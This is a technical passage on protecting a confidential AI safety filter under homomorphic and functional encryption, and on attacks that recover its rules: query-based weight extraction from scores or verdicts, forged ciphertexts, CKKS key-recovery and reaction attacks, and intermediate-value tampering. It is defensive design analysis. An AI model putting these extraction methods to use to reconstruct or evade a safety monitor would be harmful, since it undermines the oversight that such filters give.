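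If decryption needs only some of the parties, the company can get extra answers by spreading its requests across different groups, but only up to a limit. Suppose n parties hold parts of the key, any t of them can decrypt, and each takes part in at most q decryptions. Together they take part at most nq times, and each answer uses up t of these, so the company gets at most nq/t answers. With five parties, any three of whom can decrypt, and a cap of 1200 each, the total is 2000. If k of the parties secretly help the company, each answer still needs t − k honest ones, and the limit becomes

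(n − k)q / (t − k).

One dishonest party raises the total from 2000 to 2400, and two raise it to 3600. Three dishonest parties can decrypt without anyone else, so the cap no longer limits them, and they can also decrypt the filter's weights.

The agency could also split the filter itself. *Making Public Key Functional Encryption Function Private, Distributively* presents a system in which each server produces a share of the answer. All the shares together add up to the answer, but an incomplete set reveals nothing. A linear filter shows the idea without any encryption:

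| | Weight for a | Weight for b | Weight for c | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 17 | −5 | 8 | 20 |
| Server 2 | −14 | 7 | −9 | −24 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 |

For a conversation with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the first server gets 32 and the second gets −31, which add up to the correct score of 1. If the agency chooses the first server's numbers at random and does the arithmetic modulo a large number, neither server learns anything about the real weights from its own row. Either server can stop the company's tests by refusing to answer. The company could run one server and the agency the other, but in this simple version the agency would then have to read every conversation. If one organisation controls both servers, it can add the rows to recover the filter's weights.

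### Attribute-based encryption

Cryptographers build the special key partly out of attribute-based encryption (ABE). Tcholakian, Gorna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Sovereign Identity for Consented and Content-Based Access to Medical Records Using Blockchain*, use ABE to let patients decide who can open their records. They describe four algorithms:

- **Setup** produces a public key and a master key.
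- **Key generation** uses the master key to make a personal key for someone with given attributes.
- **Encryption** uses the public key to lock a message under a policy.
- **Decryption** opens the message if the attributes in the personal key satisfy the policy.

This is ciphertext-policy ABE. Suppose the agency encrypts a report under the policy "(physicist AND cleared) OR inspector". A cleared physicist or any inspector can decrypt it, but a physicist without clearance can't. Tcholakian and colleagues give an example of the same form, (A AND B) OR D, but wrongly state that someone with A and B cannot decrypt.

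The lock works by splitting a secret number. *Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes a policy as a matrix with a row for each attribute in the policy. A person's attributes satisfy the policy if some combination of the rows for those attributes gives (1, 0, …, 0). For the agency's report, the rows could be (1, 1) for physicist, (0, −1) for cleared and (1, 0) for inspector. The physicist and cleared rows add up to (1, 0), and the inspector row is already (1, 0), so a cleared physicist or any inspector satisfies the policy.

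To lock the report, the agency picks a secret number s that opens it and a random number r. It multiplies each row by (s, r), which gives s + r, −r and s. With s = 50 and r = 8, the shares are 58 for physicist, −8 for cleared and 50 for inspector. A cleared physicist adds 58 and −8 to get 50. The number 58 alone doesn't reveal s, because r could be any number. Real schemes also mix a different random number into each person's key. That number cancels out only when all the shares come from the same person, so an uncleared physicist and a cleared accountant can't combine their keys to open the report.

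Key-policy ABE, which puts the policy in the key, looks more like a filter. Suppose someone encrypts the word "block" with a conversation's features as the attributes, and the company has a key with the policy "mentions a restricted material AND asks for quantities". The company can decrypt the word exactly when the conversation meets both conditions.

With ordinary attribute-based encryption, the company learns the verdict, but it can also read the policy in its key and the attributes on the ciphertext, because this kind of encryption hides only the message.

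Policies made only of AND and OR also pose a practical difficulty. Li and colleagues call them monotone, meaning that gaining an attribute never takes away access. In the three-weight filter, however, a sign of coursework can change the verdict from block to allow, so such a filter needs a version of ABE that accepts more general computations as policies.

### A circuit that works once

The special key also needs a garbled circuit, an encrypted version of a computation that someone can run on one input without seeing the values inside. Andrew Yao introduced the technique in talks in the 1980s, according to *Garbling Schemes*. A circuit consists of gates, such as AND, connected by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. The maker garbles it by picking two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and writing a four-row table for every gate.

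For example, take an AND gate whose first input has the labels 417 for 0 and 902 for 1. The second input has 233 for 0 and 658 for 1, and the output has 115 for 0 and 780 for 1. The table is:

| Labels that open the row | Label inside |
|---|---|
| 417 and 233 | 115 |
| 417 and 658 | 115 |
| 902 and 233 | 115 |
| 902 and 658 | 780 |

The maker encrypts each row with the two labels that open it and shuffles the rows. Someone who has labels 902 and 233 can open one row and get label 115, without knowing whether any of these labels means 0 or 1. They then use 115 with another label to open a row of the next gate. Opening a row of the last gate gives the answer in plaintext.

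The circuit protects its contents only if the person running it has just one label for each input wire. With both labels for one of a gate's two input wires and one label for the other, that person could open two rows of the gate's table and compare the results. A garbled filter would therefore work for only one conversation, and the agency would have to garble the whole filter again before the next one.

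### A key that reveals only the answer

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2012) solved the reuse problem in *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* by combining FHE, garbled circuits and ABE. Their construction first hides only the input, and a later step hides the function too. Suppose for now that a customer wants to hide a conversation x, and the company has a key for a filter f that everyone can read.

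The construction uses a two-outcome form of attribute-based encryption (ABE), in which the sender locks two messages together and the key opens one if the policy is true and the other if it is false. An ordinary ABE scheme that accepts general policies can do this if the sender locks one message for keys with the policy and the other for keys with its opposite.

To encrypt the conversation, the customer does the following:

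1. Create a new pair of FHE keys and encrypt x with them.
2. Garble the FHE decryption procedure, with the FHE secret key built in. The garbled circuit has one input wire for each bit of the ciphertext that it will decrypt, and two labels for each wire.
3. Lock each pair of labels with two-outcome ABE, using the encrypted x as the attributes.

The company can read the attributes, but this is harmless because they are ciphertexts. It receives the locked labels and the garbled circuit, but no FHE secret key.

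The company's special key for f is a set of ABE keys, one for each wire. The policy in the first key is "applying f to this encrypted input gives a ciphertext whose first bit is 1", and the other keys have the same policy for the remaining bits. Each key therefore opens the label that matches the correct bit of the encrypted result. The company feeds these labels into the garbled circuit, which decrypts the result and gives the company f(x).

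Suppose the encrypted result is only three bits, 101. The company gets the label for 1 on the first wire, 0 on the second and 1 on the third. These labels let it decrypt 101 and learn the verdict. It can't use the circuit to decrypt anything else, including the conversation, because it doesn't have the labels for those ciphertexts.

The scheme is efficient because the garbled circuit is small. The circuit contains only the decryption procedure, and FHE results are no harder to decrypt when f is complicated. The size of each encryption in Goldwasser and colleagues' scheme therefore doesn't depend on the size of the filter, but it does grow with the filter's depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another.

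The company can safely hold only one such key. If it also had a key for a second filter, and that filter's result was 110, it would have both labels for the second and third wires. It could then run the garbled circuit on 100 and 111 as well as on the two real results. The garbled circuit's security guarantee would no longer hold, and the extra ciphertexts might reveal part of the conversation. Goldwasser and colleagues' scheme can support several keys if the number is fixed in advance, but each encryption then grows with that number.

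### Hiding the filter

The policies in the company's ABE keys still describe f. To hide it, the agency encrypts the filter's description with an ordinary secret key k, which gives a ciphertext c_f. It then issues the special key for a different function:

U(m, k) = the result of decrypting c_f with k and applying the filter inside to m.

The company can read U, but sees only a procedure for decrypting c_f and running the result. For U to work, the encrypted input must contain both k and the conversation m. The company applies its special key to this input and gets the verdict, f(m). The agency garbles the filter once and the company can use it on any number of encoded conversations, which makes it the reusable garbled circuit of the paper's title. *Fully Key-Homomorphic Encryption, Arithmetic Circuit ABE and Compact Garbled Circuits* (2014) later reduced the garbled filter to about the size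 of the original circuit.

The key k must stay secret from the company, which already has c_f and could use k to decrypt the rules without running a single test. The agency, or somebody it trusts with the rules, must therefore encode every conversation before the company can filter it. Goldwasser and colleagues call the general idea token-based obfuscation. The company has a program it cannot read and needs a new token for each input.

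The agency can count tokens just as it can count decryptions. A company that runs the filter twice on the same token gets the same verdict, so keeping old tokens doesn't give it extra tests. The agency can also end the arrangement by no longer issuing tokens.

For a small filter, though, this design offers little benefit. In the simplest version, the agency reads each conversation to encode it. It could then apply the three weights itself, with about four multiplications and additions, and send back the verdict. With FHE, the agency would not see the conversation at all. Standard protocols for computing on two parties' secrets could let the agency encode a conversation without reading it, but they would add more work to an already complicated system. Reusable garbled circuits become more attractive when the filter is very large but not very deep, because encoding a conversation can then take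 much less computation than filtering it.

The agency might try to avoid encoding conversations by encrypting its rules instead. It would encrypt them once and issue a key for each conversation m, for the function "apply the hidden rules to m". But this would require a million keys a day, and the construction is secure only for a limited number of keys chosen in advance.

### Updating a hidden filter

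The proof from Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that the attacker picks the function before seeing any encoded inputs. This suits a filter whose rules never change. If the agency revises its rules after seeing how they perform, it would have to create new keys for each version or use a stronger scheme.

In *Function-Private Functional Encryption in the Private-Key Setting*, Brakerski and Segev allow functions and messages to arrive in any order and want the holder of the keys to learn only the results. With two filters and three encoded conversations, the company would learn six verdicts, one for each filter on each conversation.

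Proving that c_f hides the filter requires k to be completely secret, but every encoded conversation contains k. Brakerski and Segev therefore encrypt the filter twice, with two independent keys k and k′. An encoded conversation normally contains k and an empty slot for k′. Since k′ never appears, the proof can undetectably replace the second copy of the filter with a different one. It then switches the encoded conversations to the second copy, so that the first copy can be replaced too.

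Brakerski and Segev's method can turn any sufficiently general functional encryption scheme into one that hides functions, but it keeps the original scheme's limit on the number of keys. The known schemes without such a limit rest on stronger assumptions, including some about obfuscation. Their example is a person who stores encrypted files with an online service and wants to hide the searches. That person already encrypts the files, so secret encoding adds no work. In the nuclear example, however, the conversations start with the company, so the agency has to take part every time.

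### When anyone can encode a conversation

The company would find it much easier to encrypt conversations itself. Public-key functional encryption allows this because anyone can encrypt an input and only the special key is restricted. Even if the key reveals nothing about the filter except its answers, the company can make up a conversation, encrypt it, apply its key and read the verdict without the agency knowing.

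Boneh, Raghunathan and Segev (2013), in *Function-Private Identity-Based Encryption*, describe this problem with an email gateway. A user gives the gateway a key that recognises urgent messages but wants to keep the criteria for urgency secret. The gateway can test whether messages from the user's spouse count as urgent by writing one, encrypting it with the public key and checking how its own key classifies it. A payment gateway could use the same method to test whether a suspected item is on a secret list of sensitive goods.

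They show that function privacy is still possible for exact matches if the secret is hard enough to guess. In identity-based encryption, a key opens messages addressed to one identity, which can be a keyword as well as a person. Their definition requires that nobody can distinguish a key for the secret keyword from a key for a completely random one. If the gateway knows that the keyword is one of two words, it can test both, so no scheme can meet the definition in that case. The keyword has to come from a distribution with enough min-entropy, a measure of how hard the most likely value is to guess. A distribution has h bits of min-entropy if its most likely value has probability

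2^(−h).

A keyword chosen uniformly at random from 1000 materials has about 10 bits of min-entropy, while a random 128-bit password has 128. Boneh and colleagues require the min-entropy to grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter, because otherwise an efficient attacker has a realistic chance of guessing the keyword.

In this method, the authority picks a random seed, uses it to turn the keyword into a value that looks random, and issues a key for that value along with the seed. People who encrypt messages don't know the seed, so each message contains several pieces. The gateway uses its seed to combine them into a ciphertext that its key can open.

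A follow-up, *Function-Private Subspace-Membership Encryption*, extends this to tests of whether a list of numbers lies in a secret subspace, such as a plane through the origin. Such tests are still far from a useful safety filter, which has to block many inputs that are easy to guess.

If each test took a full second on one processor, the company could use a thousand processors to run 12,000 tests in 12 seconds, enough to make a good copy of *HE-OFT*'s smallest classifier. In a day, it could run more than 86 million. A slower scheme would only make this take longer. The filter can't keep count of the tests, because the company can always restore the copy it started with.

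The agency also could not easily take the key back. Li and colleagues' scheme lets a data owner revoke access by having the cloud tighten the policies on stored ciphertexts, but it assumes that the cloud does not give revoked users the original ciphertexts. In the nuclear example, the company would be both the cloud and the revoked user, so it would already have the original ciphertexts. It could also keep encoding new conversations and applying its old key to them.

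### Why the owner has to stay involved

The same problem arises in any system where one party contributes its secret and then leaves. *Secure Computation on the Web* (Halevi, Lindell and Pinkas, 2011) studies computations in which people visit a server one at a time, each contributing an input and leaving, and the server announces a result at the end. In an ordinary secure computation, everyone takes part at the same time and fixes their inputs before learning the result. Here, the server and the last visitor can collude to try one input after another and see the result of each.

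Suppose five people vote on a motion that needs three yes votes to pass, and the first four vote no, yes, yes, no. If the fifth person votes no and learns only that the motion failed, the first four could have cast zero, one or two yes votes. But a fifth voter who works with the server can try both votes. The motion fails with a no and passes with a yes, so the voter learns that exactly two of the first four voted yes.

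Halevi and colleagues call what remains after the honest people have left the residual function. If the first i people have contributed x₁, …, xᵢ, it is

g(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁, …, xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ).

The server and the remaining visitors can compute g on as many inputs as they like. No protocol can reveal less than this unless the earlier visitors come back. Halevi and colleagues give protocols that reveal nothing more for several kinds of function, including majority votes. They also point out that "fully homomorphic encryption does not solve the problem".

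For a safety filter, the agency is the first visitor and its rules are x₁. The company supplies the conversation and runs the server. After the agency leaves, the residual function is the filter. So if the company can get verdicts without help from the agency or anyone else outside its control, it can test the filter on as many conversations as it likes, whatever kind of encryption the agency used.

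*Hosting Services on an Untrusted Cloud* (Boneh, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) studies how a provider could have a cloud company run software that contains secrets, even if the cloud is working with some of the software's users. The obfuscated program checks who is sending each request and communicates with that user in a way the cloud can't read. The cloud can't invent a user, so it can't run its own tests without a real user's help.

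This helps if the host has no access to the service as a user. In the nuclear example, the company needs the verdicts to do its job, and one dishonest user could allow unlimited testing, since the program can't reliably count its own runs. The scheme also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation and a limit, known in advance, on how many users are corrupt. *Making Public Key Functional Encryption Function Private, Distributively* removes that limit by dividing the service among several clouds, but the owner then has to trust that they won't all collude.

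The designs place the power to limit queries with different parties:

| Design | Who obtains the verdict first | Who can limit the company's tests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, agency decrypts | Agency | Agency | The agency must always be online |
| FHE, several parties decrypt | The parties together | The honest parties | Enough dishonest parties can decrypt the rules |
| Filter split among servers | Whoever combines the answers | Any honest server | Servers that collude can test without limit |
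| Special key, agency encodes conversations | Company | Agency | The agency must encode every conversation, and normally reads it |
| Special key, anyone encodes conversations | Company | Nobody | The company can test offline, without limit or record |
| Obfuscated service with authenticated users | The user | Nobody, if the company controls one user | Needs indistinguishability obfuscation |

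## What a cheating host or user learns beyond the verdicts

An agency that decrypts every result can limit the company's tests, but only if the company sends it genuine results from the filter. A malicious company could substitute any other ciphertext, and decryption alone wouldn't expose this, because FHE lets anyone turn valid ciphertexts into new valid ones.

In the three-weight example, the ciphertext 5028 encrypts the weight 3. The company can add 1 to get 5029, which decrypts to 4, without knowing either weight. Cryptographers call such ciphertexts malleable. Many ordinary encryption schemes reject altered ciphertexts, but a homomorphic scheme that did this would be useless, since every computation alters ciphertexts.

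### Decrypting whatever arrives

If the agency returns scores, the company can ignore the conversation and send only 5028. The agency decrypts it and replies with 3, the first weight. The company can learn the other numbers with three more requests.

Returning only verdicts doesn't prevent this. The company can subtract 2 from the ciphertext and send 5026, which decrypts to 1, so the agency answers "block". The company can then subtract 3 instead and send 5025, which decrypts to 0, so the agency answers "allow". The weight is therefore above 2 but not above 3. Test conversations can't reveal the weight's size, because doubling all the filter's numbers would leave every verdict the same.

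The agency loses even more if its answers reveal the key, because the company can then decrypt all the weights and needs no further answers. As Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) explain in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, decryption combines the ciphertext with the secret key, so a malformed ciphertext can make parts of the key appear in the output. In one early scheme, a ciphertext made of two constants decrypts to the key itself. A key holder could easily recognise that ciphertext, but hosts often also hold encryptions of the key for bootstrapping, and these look like any other ciphertext. Viand and colleagues report that practical key-recovery attacks exist for all major FHE schemes. Most published systems avoid the problem by assuming a semi-honest host.

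### Recovering the key from yes-or-no answers

*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server can recover a client's whole key without the client returning any decrypted numbers. The client decrypts the server's results and asks the server to try again if the numbers are outside the expected range. The server only needs to see whether the client asks again.

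The key is a long list of numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. The server uses public key material to make ciphertexts that pass or fail the range check depending on one chosen number in the list. One answer tells it whether that number is zero, and a second gives the sign if it isn't. If most of the list is zeros, the server can test many numbers at once and needs far fewer answers:

| Numbers in the key | How many are not zero | Answers needed, on average |
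|---|---|---|
| 4096 | About two thirds | 6832 |
| 16,384 | About two thirds | 27,313 |
| 65,536 | About two thirds | 109,232 |
| 65,536 | 128 | 1801 |

In the first three results, the attack used close to the fewest answers possible. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a number with three equally likely values contains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Finding 4096 such numbers from answers alone therefore takes at least 6492 answers on average, and the attack used 5% more. The attack took 30 seconds for the smallest key and a little over two hours for the key in the third row.

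The attack needs both a visible reaction and a set of rotation keys that the client has published, which let a server rearrange the numbers inside a ciphertext. Servers need these keys for bootstrapping in CKKS, but a simple linear filter may not need the full set.

Bian and colleagues recommend that clients respond the same way whether or not a result passes the check. A safety filter can do this for errors but not for verdicts, because the company has to know whether to block the conversation. Each verdict is a yes-or-no answer about a decrypted number. They did not test an attack that uses verdicts, but the agency would be unwise to assume that no such attack exists.

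Their second recommendation is to limit the number of answers per key and watch for an unusually high rate of rejections. Each forged query contains fresh randomness, so checking for repeated ciphertexts would not detect it. At a million conversations a day, 109,232 forged queries spread over a month would make up less than 0.4% of the traffic. The agency could instead encrypt the filter again under a new key before that many answers accumulate, but would have to do so at least ten times a day.

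### Keys that leak from honest results

CKKS can also leak its key when everyone follows the protocol. Most schemes remove the noise during decryption, but CKKS leaves it in the result and treats it like a rounding error. Li and Micciancio (2021) found in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that anyone who sees both a ciphertext and its decrypted value can use that noise to calculate the key.

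The three-weight filter shows why. When the company sent the encrypted scores 19,120 and 22,142, the agency found the remainders 101 and 120 before reducing them to 1 and 0. If the agency had returned the remainders, the company could have subtracted them from the encrypted scores to get 19,019 and 22,022. Both are multiples of the key, 1001, which is also their greatest common divisor.

A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (b, a), and decrypting it with the key s gives

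m′ = b + a·s,

where the arithmetic is modulo a large number. Someone who knows b, a and m′ can usually solve this equation for s. Li and Micciancio tried it on four widely used encryption libraries, after computing variances and other common functions on encrypted data. In most settings they recovered the key in all 100 attempts, and each attempt took between a few seconds and a minute. By the usual estimates, breaking the encryption directly would have taken more than 2²⁵⁶ operations.

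CKKS still has semantic security, because that definition assumes the attacker never sees a decrypted result. With an exact scheme, seeing the result should add nothing for an attacker who knows the inputs, provided decryption is always correct, because the attacker can work out the result anyway. But *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes recent work that recovered keys from mainstream libraries for exact schemes too.

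If the agency does the comparison itself and returns only a verdict, an honest-but-curious company never sees the noise, and this attack fails. This adds almost no work for the agency, but the company can no longer use scores to find borderline conversations to review.

An agency that wants to share scores can round them or add its own noise. If it adds new noise each time, the company can send the same ciphertext repeatedly and average the answers to reduce it. *HE-OFT* adds noise eight times as large as the noise in a fresh ciphertext, and averaging 64 answers would reduce the added noise to the level in a fresh ciphertext. Li and Micciancio suggest calculating the added noise from the ciphertext and a secret, so that repeating a request gives the same answer.

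The amount of noise also has to suit the computation. The encryption library OpenFHE can add it, but *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) warns that attackers can get around this protection when the settings were chosen for a different computation. It advises developers to set the noise for their exact computation and number of answers. Li and Micciancio prove that, for any number k, some approximate schemes are secure when an attacker sees k decrypted answers but completely insecure when the attacker sees k + 1.

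Added noise doesn't stop the yes-or-no attack. The attack's forged values are about four times the largest value the client accepts, and noise large enough to hide them would also make the client reject honest results.

### Proofs of correct computation

The agency could refuse to decrypt a ciphertext unless the company proves that it came from the filter. Viand and colleagues compare three ways to do this:

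- **Authentication codes.** The agency attaches secret tags to its encrypted weights, and the company combines the tags as it computes. Only the agency can make new tags, so this method cannot cover the conversation, which the company supplies.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** The company proves that it applied the filter to the agency's ciphertexts and some conversation, without revealing the conversation.
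- **Trusted hardware.** A special part of the processor isolates the program from the rest of the machine and certifies which program ran. It can run existing FHE software with few changes, but the agency has to trust the manufacturer.

A proof must show both that the company's arithmetic is right and that its inputs are within an agreed range, because the company can choose harmful inputs. In the three-weight example, a = 25 with no other features would give noise of 25 × 23 + 36 = 611, which is over the limit of about 500. The company would have done every step correctly, but the ciphertext would decrypt to the wrong number. Viand and colleagues build a scheme that requires both, and it stays secure even if the company can see the decryption of every result that passes.

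These proofs take a lot of computation because FHE and proof systems use different kinds of arithmetic. In the schemes Viand and colleagues consider, a single ciphertext contains at least 16,384 numbers. The computation repeatedly reduces these to remainders, and the company has to prove that each remainder is correct. Viand and colleagues let the numbers grow before reducing them, which in one example cuts the work for this part of the proof by a factor of about eight. The steps that control noise are the hardest to prove. A linear filter that leaves the comparison to the agency avoids most of these steps, so it should be easier to prove than most filters. Bian and colleagues still consider such proofs too slow for most practical systems.

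Even a perfect proof shows only that the company ran the filter on some conversation, not that a user wrote that conversation. The company could submit test conversations, or run the filter on harmless text while letting the real conversation through unchecked.

### Splitting the work with the user

Some systems avoid the slowest parts of encrypted inference by giving them to the user. The server computes weighted sums on ciphertexts. The user, who holds the key, decrypts these sums, applies the nonlinear step and encrypts the results for the next layer.

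Having the user do the nonlinear steps can greatly reduce memory use. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* tried to run a network with 12 blocks of layers entirely on the server. One block ran, but the setup for running several in sequence needed more than the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. When the user did the nonlinear steps, the whole network ran with less than 10 gigabytes and took 6683 seconds for one input. The user sees every intermediate value in this design, so the study does not claim to keep the model confidential.

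#### Altering hidden values

Other systems hide the intermediate values from the user. The server subtracts a random number, called a mask, from each value before the user decrypts it. The user then has the masked value and the server has the mask, and they carry out the nonlinear step together without either seeing the true value. This works if both sides are semi-honest.

A malicious user can add a number to the masked value, which changes the true value by the same amount, without the server detecting it. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) uses this to recover a model that returns only labels. The attack starts from an input on the border between two labels, where a small change inside the network can change the label. The user can alter one intermediate value, work out what it was by watching the label, and then calculate the weights that produced it.

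On ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, the attack needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and the average error was below 0.03%. At one query a second, the attack would take about 17 years. But an attacker can recover each layer separately, so many machines could share the work.

Splitting the work made this network easier to copy exactly than if it had run as an ordinary unencrypted service. Queries to an ordinary service cannot determine every weight, because some changes, such as swapping two units inside the network together with their connections, never affect the answer. Chen and Fan can recover every weight in its original position because they can alter individual values inside the network. A linear filter has no hidden layers to attack, so this attack matters more for the larger networks that might check what a linear filter flags.

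Some protocols detect such changes, but they need considerably more computation and communication. Running the entire network on the server under FHE also prevents the attack, because the user never handles an intermediate value.

#### Shuffling the values

SAFHIRE, an image classification system, lets the user see shuffled intermediate values. The server applies one layer of weights, puts the outputs in a secret order and returns them with some encryption noise. Its designers argued that the shuffling and noise together protect the model.

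*Shuffling is Not Enough* shows that neither adding noise to a layer's outputs nor shuffling them gives much protection. The outputs are whole multiples of a fixed step, and the user can decrypt them correctly only if the noise is less than half a step, so the user can remove the noise by rounding. If one input to a layer is 1 and the rest are 0, the outputs are the weights attached to that input, plus any constants the layer adds. Suppose those weights are 3, 2 and −1, and the user receives 2.1, −0.9 and 3.2. Rounding gives 2, −1 and 3, which are the correct weights in a different order. Choosing a new order for every query doesn't help, because the numbers stay the same.

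A layer with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. For a network with 21 layers and 0.27 million parameters, the total was 5712, or one query for about 47 parameters. This attack needs far fewer queries than SEEK, but it recovers less. The user learns which weights share an input, but not which output each weight feeds. In layers after the first, the user also can't tell which input each group of weights belongs to.

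The unordered weights still identify a model. They were enough to tell apart 20 networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and to match all 15 fine-tuned networks to the networks they came from. The paper also reports that using them to train a copy raised the copy's accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points. But statistics from an unrelated network helped almost as much, so most of that gain probably didn't depend on the stolen weights.

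More noise would hide the weights, but it would also make the classifier much less accurate. With noise 100 times the limit for correct decryption, the attacker could still identify all 20 networks. At 1000 times the limit, the attacker identified only one, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 59.0%.

If the company or a user does the unencrypted steps of a confidential filter, they could learn its rules. If the agency does them, the workings it sees are those of its own filter, but it may also learn more about the conversation.

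### What the host can always see

Even when everyone is honest, the host knows which operations it performs and how many. In the genomic study, the server can see the length of the input, the size of every message, the order of the operations and how long they take. A company running an encrypted neural network would similarly learn the number of layers and the size of each.

The agency can hide the true number of weights by adding encrypted zeros, since the company can't distinguish them from real weights. Hiding the kind of computation is harder because the company would have to run a universal circuit, a general-purpose program that takes an encrypted description of the actual computation as input. Viand and colleagues expect this to be too slow in most cases.

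The company also has to calculate the features that it multiplies by the encrypted weights. In the three-weight filter, a is the number of mentions of restricted materials, so the company needs a list of those materials. If the list is the secret, encrypting the weight 3 doesn't protect it. The agency could instead ask the company to count every word in a large vocabulary, and the agency could assign an encrypted weight of zero to the words that don't matter. The filter would be larger, but the company couldn't see from the filter which words were on the list. A linear probe has a similar advantage, because its features are values that the language model calculates anyway.

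Timing can reveal more than the filter's size. The encrypted operations usually take the same time whatever the weights are, but the agency's response time might vary. If the agency does an extra check before answering "block", the delay reveals the verdict before the reply arrives. In the genomic study, the input's length alone determines when the server contacts the user, so the decrypted values can't change the schedule.

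### Circuit privacy

The key holder can learn something from the noise in a result. In the three-weight example, the agency knows how much noise it put into each ciphertext. The noise in the company's sum is

23a + 42b + 19c + 36.

For the conversation with a = 1 and b = 1, this comes to 101, and the score is 1. Infinitely many combinations of a, b and c would give a score of 1, but only two of them also give noise of 101: the real one, and a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1. The agency has therefore learned much more about the conversation than its score.

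Circuit privacy prevents this by making the result look like a fresh encryption of the answer, whatever computation produced it. In the nuclear example, it protects the conversation from the agency. It protects the rules from the user when the user holds the key and the rule owner runs the filter, as in Banno and colleagues' monitor.

One method, noise flooding, hides the original noise by adding much more random noise. The company could add a random multiple of 20 to its sum, which changes the noise but not the score. With a key of 1001, only about 50 different multiples fit before decryption fails, so real systems need larger keys and ciphertexts. Bootstrapping can also replace the old noise, but it takes far more computation than a weighted sum. Viand and colleagues say the noise usually reveals little beyond the result, so some systems may reasonably leave out this protection.

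## How many questions it takes to recover the rules

Suppose everyone follows the protocol, the encryption leaks nothing, and an attacker sees only the filter's answers. The number of answers the attacker needs to recover the rules then depends mostly on whether the filter returns scores or verdicts, and on how exact a copy the attacker wants.

### Recovering the weights from scores

As shown earlier, four scores are enough to recover the three-weight filter. An empty conversation gives the constant, and one more conversation for each feature gives that feature's weight.

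A linear filter with d features has d weights and a constant, so an attacker must recover d + 1 numbers. Each score gives the attacker one linear equation in these numbers, and d + 1 independent equations are enough to solve for all of them. Fewer scores are never enough. For example, if no query includes feature c, its weight could be anything.

Returning a probability instead of a score doesn't help the owner. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, considered classifiers that turn a score s into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), much as Anthropic's linear probe does. An attacker can reverse this with

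s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 1 becomes a probability of about 0.731, and ln(0.731 / 0.269) gives 1 again. Tramèr and colleagues copied classifiers of this kind with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same prediction as the originals on every test input. A copy would have cost less than ten cents at $0.50 per 1000 queries, the lowest price Google then let model owners charge.

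They also copied a small neural network with one hidden layer and 2225 unknown numbers. The equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to search for a solution. With 11,125 answers, the copy still agreed with the network on 99.96% of test inputs. With only 1112 answers, it agreed on 98.2%, partly because each answer contained five probabilities.

### Recovering the weights from verdicts

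If the filter returns only verdicts, the attacker can use the halving search described earlier to find points where the verdict changes. Suppose the attacker can set each feature to any number, including fractions. With the features written as (a, b, c), the filter allows (0, 0, 0) and blocks (2, 0, 0), so the verdict changes somewhere between a = 0 and a = 2. The first five steps of the search are:

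| Value of a | Score | Verdict | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Allow | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Block | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | Allow | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| 1.375 | 0.125 | Block | 1.25 and 1.375 |
| 1.3125 | −0.0625 | Allow | 1.3125 and 1.375 |

The range narrows toward a = 4/3 and is about 0.002 wide after ten queries. The same search along b shows that the verdict changes at b = 2. Adding signs of coursework to an empty conversation can't get it blocked, so the attacker starts the search along c from (2, 0, 0), which the filter blocks, and finds that the verdict changes at c = 2.

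At each of these points, the weighted sum equals the threshold. If the threshold is T, the weight of a is T ÷ (4/3) = 3T/4 and the weight of b is T/2. At the third point, 2 × 3T/4 plus twice the weight of c equals T, so the weight of c is −T/4. Setting T to 4 gives the filter's actual weights, 3, 2 and −1. Any other positive T gives a filter that returns the same verdicts, so the attacker recovers the weights only up to a common scale.

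Each halving adds one binary digit of precision, so recovering d weights to n binary digits takes about d × n verdicts, plus a few to find starting points. Recovering a filter with 4096 features takes 4097 scores, or about 41,000 verdicts at ten binary digits per weight. A company that gets a million verdicts a day receives that many in an hour.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proved that a search like this works for any linear filter whose features can take any value, if the attacker starts with one blocked input and one allowed input. To find a feature that affects the verdict, the attacker first replaces the blocked input's features one at a time with those of the allowed input. The verdict must change at some point, and the feature whose replacement changes it must have a nonzero weight. This takes at most d queries. The attacker then measures the other weights relative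 to that feature's weight.

In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Dana Angluin showed how to reconstruct a finite automaton, the kind of machine Banno and colleagues used for safety rules, by asking whether it accepts chosen sequences. Angluin's learner can also propose an automaton and get a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. A filter won't supply counterexamples, but an attacker can look for them by comparing the proposed automaton with the filter on random sequences.

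### The most that a verdict can reveal

However cleverly the attacker chooses the questions, k verdicts carry at most k bits of information about the rules. To see why, suppose the owner picked the rules from N equally likely possibilities. The attacker's first query is always the same, the second can depend on the first verdict, and so on. After k queries there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of verdicts, and the attacker makes one final guess for each sequence. These guesses can be right for at most 2ᵏ of the N possibilities, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most

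2ᵏ / N.

The attacker needs at least log₂ N verdicts to be certain of recovering the rules. Choosing queries at random doesn't lower this minimum, because it amounts to picking a fixed strategy at random, and the minimum applies to every fixed strategy.

Information theory gives the same limit without assuming that the possibilities are equally likely:

I(R; V₁, …, Vₖ) ≤ H(V₁, …, Vₖ) ≤ k.

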